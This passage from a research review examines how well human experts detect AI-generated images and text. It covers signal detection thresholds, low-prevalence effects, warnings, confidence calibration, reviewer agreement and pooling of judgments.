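No one appears to have published a direct replication. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being AI-written, still relies on Russell and colleagues for the claim that detection depends on the reader. It does not determine whether the reviewers recognize AI writing or merely suspect it.

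The closest later study provides much weaker evidence. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and found that on average they could not tell AI-written from human-written text. People who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate (correlation 0.35). The paper calls this an effect of "domain expertise", but knowing about fake news is different from knowing how language models write.

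The correlation may not reflect skill. About 98% of the texts were AI-written, so anyone inclined to answer "machine" would score well without being able to tell AI text from human text. People who know a lot about fake news may simply be more suspicious. The small number of human texts also weakens the main finding. If 2% of the judgments were of human texts, there were only about 46 of them, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart.

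### Subject experts who read AI text

Knowing a subject helps much less with recognizing AI-written text about it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that when peer reviewers in human-computer interaction tried to tell who had written research abstracts, their accuracy did not significantly exceed chance. Ramos lists two similar results, one from eight spine surgeons who read application statements and one from six people, including running coaches, who judged half-marathon training plans. The groups are so small that the studies could easily have missed a real ability, but none of these results suggests a large one.

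Text about a familiar subject can be correct and conventional whoever wrote it. A coach who reads a sensible training plan has no reason to suspect AI, because good coaches write sensible plans too. The frequent users in Russell's study relied on clues in wording and structure, which a coach has no special knowledge of. The articles they read also required no specialist knowledge, and factual errors were not an important clue.

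Writing is a special case because people trained in it are experts in wording itself. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared readers who had a graduate degree in creative writing with other college-educated readers. When the AI text came from ordinary prompts, the trained readers tended to reject the passages that detection software scored as most AI-like. Their odds of choosing a passage for its style fell by a factor of 6.3 for each one-unit rise in the software's score. The other readers' choices were much less closely related to the score.

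But the advantage depended on how the AI text was made. The detection software flagged 97% of the texts from ordinary prompts and only 3% of those from models with further training. If the trained readers were reacting to the same signs as the software, further training would remove most of those signs. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* also measured which passage people preferred, so it shows that they disliked AI-sounding prose, but not that they knew AI wrote it.

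### Which expertise suits which flaw

The results make more sense if we consider what is wrong with an item and who has had the chance to learn about that kind of fault.

| Sign or flaw | Who is best placed to notice it |
|---|---|
| A detail that breaks the rules of the subject, such as a pattern no disease produces | A subject specialist who is checking for it |
| Stock phrases, odd texture or digital noise | Someone who has seen a lot of output from that generator or a similar one |
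| Unusual perfection, such as a very straight spine | Someone who knows both how much real cases vary and that AI tends to smooth them |
| An invalid step or an unsuitable method | A specialist in that part of the subject |
| A changed result in an otherwise real image | Possibly nobody, by eye |

The third row covers the software experts who took an API design's consistency as a sign that a skilled human had written it. They knew the subject but lacked knowledge of AI. A heavy AI user with no experience of APIs might have known that models produce very regular work but been unable to tell whether this design was unusually regular.

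Familiarity with AI can only supplement knowledge of the subject when checking for errors. The First Proof referees found that AI-written proofs tend to skimp on the hardest step. A reader who knows this can look there first, but only a mathematician from the field can decide whether that step works.

The two kinds of knowledge can also become less useful for different reasons. A reader who has learned which words one model overuses may lose the advantage when the next model appears, as one of Russell's readers did. A specialist's knowledge of anatomy stays correct, but a better generator may make fewer anatomical errors for the specialist to catch.

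No study has yet measured subject expertise and experience with AI together. A good test would recruit specialists and nonspecialists, with frequent and infrequent users of AI in each group, and show them fakes from several generators. Only some of the fakes would break a rule of the subject. If the account above is right, specialists should do better mainly on the fakes that break a rule, while frequent AI users should do better on both kinds, at least until the generator changes. The test would need many images of each kind so that no group's result depends on a single image.

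## How warnings and rarity change what reviewers report

A reviewer's verdict depends on expectations as well as knowledge. A reviewer who expects nearly every item to be genuine wants stronger evidence before flagging one than a reviewer who has just read a warning about fakes. Signal detection theory treats this as a choice of threshold, which response bias (c) measures.

Reviewers can strongly favor one answer even when they can barely tell real evidence from synthetic. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, trained a model to turn a standard MRI scan of a pituitary tumor into diffusion-weighted images, which normally require a separate scan. Two neuroradiologists with 10 and 12 years of MRI experience then judged 75 real and 75 synthetic images.

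| | Synthetic images flagged | Real images flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologist 1 | 17% | 20% | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Neuroradiologist 2 | 20% | 16% | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Both readers called more than 80% of the images real, although half were synthetic. (The paper's breakdown by image type differs from these rates by one image per reader, a negligible difference.) Each d′ has a margin of error of about 0.5, so neither differs clearly from zero, and both are well below the roughly 1.3 that radiologists reached on synthetic X-rays. The two readers tended to flag the same images (intraclass correlation 0.85), probably because both reacted to visible features unrelated to the images' origin.

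### The threshold that costs least

A bias toward one answer can be reasonable, because the best threshold depends on how common targets are and how serious each kind of error is.

Suppose a share p of the items are targets. Let L be how many times more likely a given amount of evidence is to come from a target than from a non-target. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the item is a target are L × p/(1 − p). The reviewer should flag the item if passing it has the higher expected cost:

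L × p/(1 − p) × cost of a miss > cost of a false alarm

The smallest L that justifies a flag is β, the older index of bias. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln β = ln[(1 − p)/p] + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal spread, ln L equals d′ times the distance of the evidence above the midpoint between the curves. At the threshold, that distance is c, so

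c = ln β / d′

When targets and non-targets are equally common, and misses and false alarms are equally harmful, ln β is zero and the best threshold is the midpoint. The best threshold is higher when targets are rare and lower when misses are more harmful.

Take a reviewer with a d′ of 1.3 and a prevalence of 1%. The first term is ln 99, or 4.60. If both errors cost the same, the best c is 4.60/1.3, or about 3.5. The table shows what happens in 10,000 items, 100 of them targets, as misses become more costly:

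| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Targets caught, of 100 | Non-targets flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 13 | 78 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.0 | 74 | 2,577 | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | −1.8 | 99 | 8,618 | 1.1% |

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best reviewer flags almost nothing and would catch about two targets per 100,000 items. If a miss is 100 times as bad, that nearly offsets the rarity of targets. The reviewer then catches 74% of the targets, but only about one in 36 flagged items is a target.

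In practice, people have to guess both the prevalence and how much harm each kind of error does. A tenfold error in either guess changes the best c by 2.3/d′, which is a whole row of the table here. The extreme thresholds also depend on the far tails of the two curves, where the assumption of normality is least reliable, so the 3.5 is only a sign that the threshold should be very high.

As d′ approaches zero, the threshold given by the formula becomes more and more extreme, unless ln β is also zero. Someone who can't tell the items apart should give them all the same answer, whichever does less harm on average. The two neuroradiologists could have answered "real" every time and been right just as often.

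### Why most flags can be wrong

The last column of the table is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged items that really are targets:

positive predictive value = p × hit rate / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

The share of a reviewer's flags that are right can fall sharply when fakes are rarer, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. In the chest X-ray test by Wang and colleagues, where 80% of the images were synthetic, 96% of the radiologists' flags were right. If only 1% of the X-rays had been synthetic and the radiologists had kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, fewer than 6% of their flags would have been right. A study with many fakes is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a flag in ordinary work, even if it measures d′ well.

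When targets are rare, even a highly skilled reviewer's flags are mostly wrong. A reviewer with a d′ of 3 and a threshold at the midpoint catches 93% of targets and flags 7% of non-targets. At 1% prevalence, only about one in eight of that reviewer's flags is correct.

Whether 35 false flags for every correct one is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. A hospital could tolerate that ratio if checking meant only retrieving the original file from the scanner's archive, but it would be too high for a journal that opened a misconduct inquiry after every flag.

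### When targets are rare

People often miss targets that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment published by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people searched pictures for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

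Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out whether rarity changes d′ or c. Each compared searches in which targets were rare, mostly appearing in 2% to 5% of displays, with searches in which about half of the displays had one. Rarity raised c by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1) but had no reliable effect on d′ (a difference of 0.13, with an interval that included zero). People apparently could still tell targets from non-targets about as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. The average shift in c may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

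The best test of experts doing their normal work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without into a hospital's workflow over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session.

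| | Cancers missed | Normal cases flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

The radiologists could see most of the cancers that were missed in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The rates suggest that the decision criterion (c) moved and that sensitivity (d′) may have fallen too, but with only 50 cases of each kind, a difference of 0.4 in d′ could easily be due to chance.

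Rarity may not explain the whole shift. In the clinic, a false alarm meant further tests for a real patient, while in the laboratory it had no consequences. Both terms of the threshold formula therefore favored more flags in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differed, but they could not have run a clinical test at 50% prevalence because the radiologists would have noticed at once.

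An experiment on fingerprints avoids this problem. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) gave about 220 people 100 pairs of prints each. Roughly half were forensic science trainees and the rest were novices. Participants wrongly matched 45% of the pairs that came from different people when such pairs made up half of the set, and 70% when they made up a tenth. Response bias changed substantially, but d′, which measures the ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, did not. The trainees were slightly better at this, but rarity affected them just as much as it affected the novices. The trainees were students with an average age of 22, so working examiners might do better.

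The evidence on d′ is less clear for identity checks. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) ran online experiments that asked people whether a face matched the photograph on an ID. Both security staff and other participants accepted more fake IDs when fakes were rare. The threshold changed most, but d′ was also lower when 10% or 90% of the IDs were fake than when half were. Some of that drop may come from the correction for perfect scores. By their description, it counts a perfect score on 10 IDs of the rarer type as 80%, and one on 50 IDs as 96%.

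People shift their thresholds in the direction given by the formula, but by much less than would be optimal if the harm from each type of error stayed the same. For the fingerprint participants, going from an even mix to one different-person pair in ten should have moved the best c by about 3.4, but their c moved by only 0.66. The extra misses are therefore not necessarily irrational, but they become a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it does with cancer.

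Rarity mainly affects people's threshold for reporting a target, so remedies tend to increase false alarms as well as hits. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's team to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the hit rate, and they also raised false alarms. Planted cases could have a similar effect in expert review.

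Adding reviewers doesn't remove a bias they all share. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that individual annotators in one condition missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items were targets, and that pooling more of their judgments did not lower the miss rate. For example, if each of three reviewers independently misses 60% of targets, a majority vote misses about 65%.

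### Feedback and effort

Laboratory studies may exaggerate the low-prevalence effect because many of them tell people after every answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people received this feedback than when they received none. When targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms that passing an item was correct, which may teach people to keep passing. Experts who review papers or code seldom get such immediate feedback.

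Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. In some experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people sorted items that varied gradually from one category to another. As one category became rarer, people began to put items in it that they would previously have left out. A referee who sees fewer serious errors might likewise start to treat small gaps in a proof as errors. The effect has not reliably appeared in visual search, so it may matter more for judgments of quality than for finding a lesion.

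Rarity can also change how hard people look. In the theory that Caruso and colleagues use, a second threshold determines when people give up the search. This is especially relevant to long proofs and programs, which take much more effort to check than a picture. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers that could look up individual figures to check AI-written financial briefs. At a 2% error rate, three in four reviewers looked up nothing. In a separate test, reviewers caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment did not test people, but an expert who rarely finds an error has a similar reason to stop checking.

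No published experiment appears to have varied the share of AI-made items that experts see while holding all else constant. Comparing existing studies doesn't help much. Wang and colleagues used by far the highest share of fakes in the X-ray and polyp tests, yet their radiologists were among the most reluctant to flag images as fake. The radiologists didn't know the share and got no feedback. If they thought missing a fake was as bad as flagging a real image, their threshold would have suited a test in which about a quarter of the images were synthetic.

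Knowing the true share of deepfakes (videos that AI has made or altered) may not remove the bias either. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), lay viewers knew that half of the videos they would see were deepfakes, but they still leaned toward answering "real".

### What a warning changes

A warning can make people flag items on weaker evidence. It can also make them look for something they would otherwise have ignored, such as the texture of an X-ray they are reading for pneumonia. According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, noticing one abnormality in an image can make a radiologist less likely to notice others.

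These effects change measured d′ differently. Suppose a radiologist who checks an image for AI generation has a d′ of 1.3 and no bias, but without a warning checks only one image in five and passes the rest. The radiologist then flags 15% of the synthetic images and 5% of the real ones, which gives a measured d′ of about 0.6. If a warning leads the radiologist to check every image, the rates rise to 74% and 26%, and measured d′ rises to 1.3. A warning that only lowers the threshold for flagging an image would raise both rates but leave d′ roughly unchanged.

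Two survey experiments suggest that warnings change only people's threshold for calling a video fake. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that information about deepfakes did not help people spot manipulated political videos, but made them more likely to believe that a video was fake, even when it was real.

An experiment with passport photographs suggests that warned reviewers search for signs of the problem rather than just becoming readier to reject. Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, asked students whether a traveler's face matched a passport photo. Some of the photos were morphs, computer-made blends of the traveler's face and someone else's. Students who knew nothing about morphs accepted 68% of the 50/50 blends as a match and rejected 9% of the genuine photos. A second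 group, which had learned about morphs beforehand, accepted only 21% of the 50/50 blends. If these students had only become readier to reject photos, they would also have rejected nearly half of the genuine ones, but their errors on those remained low.

Besides the warning, however, the second group also saw example morphs, learned to look for the ghostly outline of another face, and could choose "morph" as an answer. Some of the first group may have noticed the blending and accepted the photo anyway because it looked enough like the traveler. Looking for signs of a morph also works only if they are visible. *Face morphing attacks* used better morphs, which people detected poorly, and training did not help.

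A clean test of a warning needs four groups of reviewers, two warned and two unwarned. In each pair, one group sees some AI-made or flawed items and the other sees only sound, genuine ones. Comparing the two unwarned groups shows whether reviewers notice the bad items unprompted, and comparing the two groups that see only genuine items shows how many extra false alarms the warning causes. All reviewers should answer the same neutral question, such as whether they would accept the item as evidence, because asking "Is this AI?" is itself a warning. Time spent, eye movements and the reasons given for each flag can help show whether reviewers searched differently. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes a study in which viewers' eye movements depended more consistently on whether they had been led to expect synthetic faces than on whether the faces were synthetic.

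Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, used three of these four groups. About 1,080 people in Britain watched five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Two of the groups got no warning. In the one whose videos included a deepfake, 32.9% reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% in the one that saw only genuine videos. Without the group that saw only genuine videos, a third of viewers would have seemed to notice the deepfake. The unwarned stage of Tordjman's X-ray study had no such comparison group.

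The third group knew that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Nearly half of them picked more than one video, so the 21.6% who picked only the deepfake cannot be compared directly with the one in five expected from guessing. Among those who picked exactly one video, about two in five chose the deepfake, twice the share expected by chance. The warned viewers therefore had some ability to recognize it, while the unwarned viewers showed no sign of noticing it. The warning probably led viewers to look for a deepfake, although the two groups answered different questions and the study used only one deepfake.

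### Rejecting genuine evidence

More than three quarters of the warned viewers in that experiment accused at least one genuine video. Experts who know that a test contains fakes make the same mistake, as the dermatologists did when they judged pictures of vitiligo.

The harm grows when fakes are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 figures submitted to a journal are forged, and its reviewers flag 38.5% of both forged and authentic figures, as the peer reviewers tested by Luo and colleagues did. For every 1,000 figures, they will flag about 385, of which 377 are authentic, so only 2% of the flags will be right, the same as the share of forgeries among all the figures. Lewis and colleagues derive the general result that when people do no better than chance, a flag adds nothing to what they already believed about how common fakes are.

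General suspicion also helps people who want to dismiss genuine evidence. Lewis and colleagues use the term "Liar's Dividend" for the advantage someone gains by claiming that a real video is a deepfake. A researcher could similarly claim that a genuine but inconvenient result is fake, and reviewers who had just read a warning might be more likely to believe the claim.

A more specific warning might work better, since it could help reviewers know what to look for instead of only making them more suspicious. Luo and colleagues recommend telling peer reviewers to look for biological inconsistencies, such as a protein band at the wrong molecular weight or a tumor that grows impossibly fast, but they did not test this instruction. A fair test would count how many authentic figures reviewers reject as well as how many forgeries they catch.

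## What confidence and agreement among experts are worth

Two reviewers may both pass an X-ray as genuine, one because it looks ordinary and the other because it looks slightly odd but not odd enough to flag. Asking how sure they are can recover some of this difference. People tend to trust a verdict more when several experts agree on it. But no one can tell how accurate reviewers are from their confidence or agreement without first comparing their verdicts with known answers.

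### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between how sure reviewers say they are and how often they are right. For example, when well-calibrated reviewers say they are 70% sure, they are right about 70% of the time. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) measures calibration with the over–under index, which is mean confidence minus mean accuracy. The index runs from −1 (complete underconfidence) to +1 (complete overconfidence). It can be zero even when reviewers are poorly calibrated, because overconfidence on some cases can cancel out underconfidence on others.

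Discrimination is the ability to be surer when right than when wrong. A reviewer can have good calibration without it, as reviewer C does here:

| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Stated confidence | 80% every time | 99% on 60 verdicts, 90% on 40 |
| Correct when more confident | – | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| Correct when less confident | – | 24 of 40 (60%) |
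| Over–under index | 0 | +0.15 |

C is perfectly calibrated, but C's confidence doesn't help identify which 20 verdicts are wrong. D is overconfident, yet 16 of D's 20 errors are among the less confident verdicts. An organization that knows D's record can therefore treat D's "99%" as 93% and "90%" as 60%.

The area under an ROC curve can also measure discrimination, if the analyst uses confidence to predict which verdicts are correct. The area is then the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. C scores 0.5 and D scores 0.75. The score tends to rise with d′, because someone who sees no difference between real and synthetic images has nothing to base confidence on.

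### The hard–easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. It would arise if reviewers judged their reliability from past experience and didn't notice that the task had changed.

Suppose a reviewer has learned to spot fakes from an old generator with a d′ of 2 and is well calibrated on them. The reviewer then meets fakes from other generators but still treats each impression as being as reliable as before. With equal numbers of real and fake images and no response bias, the results would be:

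| Actual d′ | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 89% |
| 2 | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 69% | 80% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% |

As the fakes improve until nobody can tell them from real images, accuracy falls by 34 points but confidence falls by only 6. A panel's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether its members can still detect a new generator's fakes.

Critics argue that part of the hard–easy effect is a statistical artifact. Imagine ten reviewers who each have a 70% chance of being right on every item and always say they are 70% sure. They are perfectly calibrated, and no item is harder than another. If a researcher labels items "hard" when half or fewer of the reviewers got them right, about 15% of items will get that label by chance. The reviewers' accuracy on those items will average 46%, so they will seem overconfident by 24 points. On the items that at least nine got right,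 they will seem underconfident by 22 points. Researchers can avoid this problem by using one group's answers to sort the items and another's to measure calibration.

The ends of the confidence scale can also distort the results. In a choice between two answers, a pure guess should be rated at 50% confidence, which is usually the lowest rating available. Any random error in the rating can then only make a guesser look overconfident. These artifacts cast doubt on the size of the effect in published studies, but they don't rule out real overconfidence of the kind in the table.

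### How sure specialists are about AI-made images

*Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (Mohr, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence with accuracy among 26 medical students and 16 doctors. Each participant saw 18 pairs of chest X-rays, each made up of a real image and an AI-altered version of it that showed a different condition. Participants chose the image they thought was real and rated their confidence from 0 (guessing) to 6 (very confident). More confident participants were no more accurate (correlation −0.01).

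Accuracy also differed significantly between the kinds of comparison, but confidence did not, which fits the hard–easy pattern. When the altered image showed pneumonia and the real one showed fluid around the lung, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was −0.50, so more confident people tended to do worse. The correlation was positive for two other kinds of comparison, at 0.35 and 0.37.

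These correlations compare people with one another, so they show that a panel organizer couldn't have picked the best readers by asking who felt sure, but not whether each reader was more confident when right. With 42 people, a correlation of −0.01 is also compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.3. Mohr and colleagues scored accuracy by how far participants moved a slider toward the correct image, so a hesitant correct answer earned less than a firm one and the accuracy score partly reflects confidence.

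In the polyp study by Sodmann and colleagues, endoscopists reported low confidence more often for AI-generated images than for real ones, and took longer over their low-confidence answers. Signal detection theory predicts this pattern from their response bias, so it doesn't necessarily mean that they half-noticed something wrong with the fakes. Their hit and false-alarm rates put the average real image about 0.8 standard deviations from their threshold between answering "real" and "fake", and the average fake only about 0.4, and they should be less sure about images closer to the threshold. The article doesn't give accuracy at each level of confidence, which would show how far to trust a confident answer.

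Graded ratings can also show that a reader's doubts contain no useful information. In *MAM-E* (2024), a radiologist with 30 years' experience rated real and synthetic mammograms on a five-point scale from "definitely synthetic" to "definitely real". The area under the ROC curve was 0.49, almost exactly chance, although with one reader and a small set of images, the test could have missed a modest ability. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (2025), sixteen radiologists rated the "realness" of brain scans from 1 to 5 and scored real scans only marginally higher than AI-generated ones.

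Decision time provides a similar signal and requires no rating. Hartung and colleagues found that students with histology experience took a median of 7.1 seconds over correct answers and 8.1 seconds over wrong ones. Students without that experience showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Harder images probably took longer because the students needed more time to gather enough evidence. A one-second difference is too small to identify individual errors. The experienced students were also slower overall despite being more accurate, so a long pause is informative only when compared with the same person's usual pace.

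### When low confidence should prompt a second review

Low confidence is useful for choosing cases for a second review when the reviewer has good discrimination, even if calibration is poor. For example, an unbiased reviewer with a d′ of 1.3 who judged 1,000 items, half of them targets, would make 258 errors. If confidence reflects how far the evidence lies from the threshold, the 300 least confident verdicts would contain 128 of those errors, compared with about 77 in a random 300.

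The other 130 errors are among the 700 more confident verdicts, so a second review of doubtful cases can't replace spot checks of the rest. The second reviewer also needs something the first didn't have, such as different training or access to the original data. A reviewer who relies on the same cues will probably find the same cases difficult and make many of the same mistakes.

Low confidence won't reveal errors that come from a false belief. The software experts who took an API design's consistency as a sign of a human author had no reason to feel unsure, and clearer consistency could make them surer. Low confidence is a better guide to errors that come from faint or conflicting evidence. If a referee accepts a proof but reports that it was hard to check, a second referee could start with the steps that caused the trouble.

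### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two reviewers each have a probability p of being right on any item, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If a is the agreement rate, solving for p gives

p = ½ [1 + √(2a − 1)]

Agreement of 85% therefore implies that each reviewer is right about 92% of the time, if we also assume that reviewers do better than chance. Without that assumption, each could instead be right about 8% of the time, because two reviewers who are nearly always wrong would agree just as often.

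Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because reviewers who trained on similar cases tend to make similar mistakes. Let r be the correlation between whether one reviewer is right and whether the other is. This adds r × p(1 − p) to the chance that both are right and the same amount to the chance that both are wrong, so

probability of agreement = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)

The same 85% agreement then implies very different levels of accuracy:

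| Correlation between reviewers, r | Accuracy implied by 85% agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.7 | 50% |

In the last row, the reviewers do no better than chance. Two studies found something close to this. Wu and colleagues tested two neuroradiologists, who agreed strongly about which MRI scans looked synthetic but performed at chance. Shapiro and colleagues tested three vitiligo specialists, who all gave the same wrong answer about the AI-generated image.

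*Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants* (2024) shows how far the simple formula can mislead. Three radiologists checked X-rays for a type of infant fracture and judged whether each image was real or synthetic. All three were right about the fracture in more than 80% of the images, but the images split fairly evenly into those whose origin none, one, two or all three of them judged correctly.

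The three radiologists all gave the same verdict on about half of the images, so any two of them agreed on about two thirds. The formula for independent reviewers would put their accuracy at 79%, but it was about 50%. The paper describes the result as substantial disagreement, yet three people guessing independently would all agree on only a quarter of the images. The correlation between one radiologist being correct and another being correct was roughly 0.33. They may have responded to the same misleading features, or they may all have leaned toward the same answer.

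Reviewers can also reach high agreement by chance when flaws are rare. Two reviewers who each flag a random 5% of items will agree on 90.5% of them. If 1% of the items are flawed, each reviewer is right 94% of the time but catches only 5% of the flaws. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would be zero here. Kappa still can't detect shared errors, because it only compares reviewers with each other.

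Agreement rates also depend on how agreement is defined. Schmitt and colleagues report that proof graders agreed roughly 90% of the time, but that figure includes grades one point apart on a four-point scale. The graders gave identical grades only 56% of the time.

Disagreement allows a firmer conclusion, because when two reviewers give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one is wrong. If they disagree on 15% of items, their average error rate must be at least 7.5%, whether or not their errors are independent. Their rate of agreement therefore limits their average accuracy to at most 92.5%, but it can't guarantee a minimum.

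### What pooling can add

Combining several reviewers' judgments can increase sensitivity because some of their errors cancel out. Suppose n reviewers have the same d′ and give graded ratings. Each rating has random error with a standard deviation of 1, and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ. ρ applies to the underlying evidence, so it differs from r, the correlation in whether reviewers' verdicts are right or wrong.

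Averaging the ratings leaves the distance between the averages for targets and non-targets at d′, but it reduces the variance of the error from 1 to [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. Dividing the distance by the new standard deviation gives

pooled d′ = d′ × √(n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

For reviewers with a d′ of 1.3, about the level of radiologists judging synthetic X-rays, the formula gives:

| Reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
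|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| No limit | no limit | 2.4 | 1.7 |

If one reviewer distinguishes sound evidence from flawed evidence with a d′ of about 1.3, four such reviewers with independent errors reach a combined d′ of about 2.6. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, they reach only 1.9, and no number of reviewers can exceed d′/√ρ, or about 2.4. An organization may then gain more from adding a reviewer with a different background than from adding several more of the same kind.

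Pooling reviewers' judgments can't create an ability that the reviewers lack. The peer reviewers who judged altered blots and tumor photographs had a d′ of zero, meaning they couldn't tell them from genuine ones, and averaging any number of such judgments leaves d′ at zero. If reviewers misread a cue and have a negative d′, their pooled judgment is wrong more often than a single reviewer's.

### Tests with doctors and forensic examiners

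*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) tested pooling the verdicts of 101 radiologists who had independently read the same 182 mammograms. A computer drew groups at random and combined their verdicts. On average, a single radiologist caught 76.2% of cancers and flagged 33.6% of the women without cancer. Groups of five caught 86.1% at about the same false-alarm rate.

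That raises d′ from about 1.1 to 1.5. A majority vote among five independent radiologists with the same average rates would have reached about 2.1, so shared errors probably prevented much of the possible gain. The benefit leveled off at around nine readers. On average, the groups still outperformed their best member.

That last result depends on who is in the group. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes a 2016 follow-up by Ralf Kurvers and colleagues that used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. Groups did better than their best member only when the members were similarly accurate. When accuracy varied too much, following the best doctor worked better.

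Reviewers of AI-generated images can differ widely in accuracy. In *Image Turing test and its applications on synthetic chest radiographs* (2023), six radiologists tried to tell real X-rays from ones made by an older kind of generator, and their accuracy in the first test ranged from 46% to 91%. If the best reader joined the two worst and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 67% of the time. Averaging graded ratings would raise this to about 76%, still well below the best reader's 91%. A panel organizer can avoid this loss only by identifying the accurate readers, which requires test items with known answers.

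Two studies of general diagnosis also favor pooling, although they use easier comparisons. *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting* (Blanchard et al., 2024) found that combining general practitioners' independent diagnoses with equal weight was clearly more accurate than the average practitioner, and that the advantage grew with group size. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli et al., 2019) found that pooling helped in online cases with groups as small as two, and that groups of nonspecialists outperformed individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields.

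The largest gains came from face comparison. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave 57 forensic face examiners 20 difficult pairs of photographs and up to three months to decide whether each pair showed the same person. Examiners answered on a seven-point scale from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The median area under the ROC curve was 0.93 for one examiner and 1.0 for the average of four. (One examiner combined with the best algorithm also beat two examiners.)

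An area of 1.0 means that a typical group of four rated every matching pair above every non-matching one. The test had only 12 matching and 8 non-matching pairs, so this is weak evidence that such groups would be perfect on other faces. Results for untrained students are more informative because they stayed below the maximum. The median area rose from 0.68 for one student to 0.88 for ten, which was still worse than the median examiner. If their errors had been independent, ten students would have reached about 0.93, so the errors were only weakly correlated, with a ρ of roughly 0.06.

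None of these studies asked experts to pool verdicts on AI-made evidence, but the infant X-ray results hint at ρ for such judgments. If the radiologists had no shared tendency to favor one answer, the correlation of 0.33 in whether their verdicts were correct corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5. Extra reviewers would then help much less than in the face test.

### Averaging, voting or following the most confident

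Averaging uses the most information, because a majority vote treats a near-guess and a firm conviction alike. The difference is small for simple judgments. For independent, unbiased reviewers with a d′ of 1.3, who are each right 74% of the time on an even mix, the expected accuracy is:

| Rule | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83% | 89% |
| Follow the most confident | 86% | 90% |
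| Average the graded ratings | 87% | 93% |

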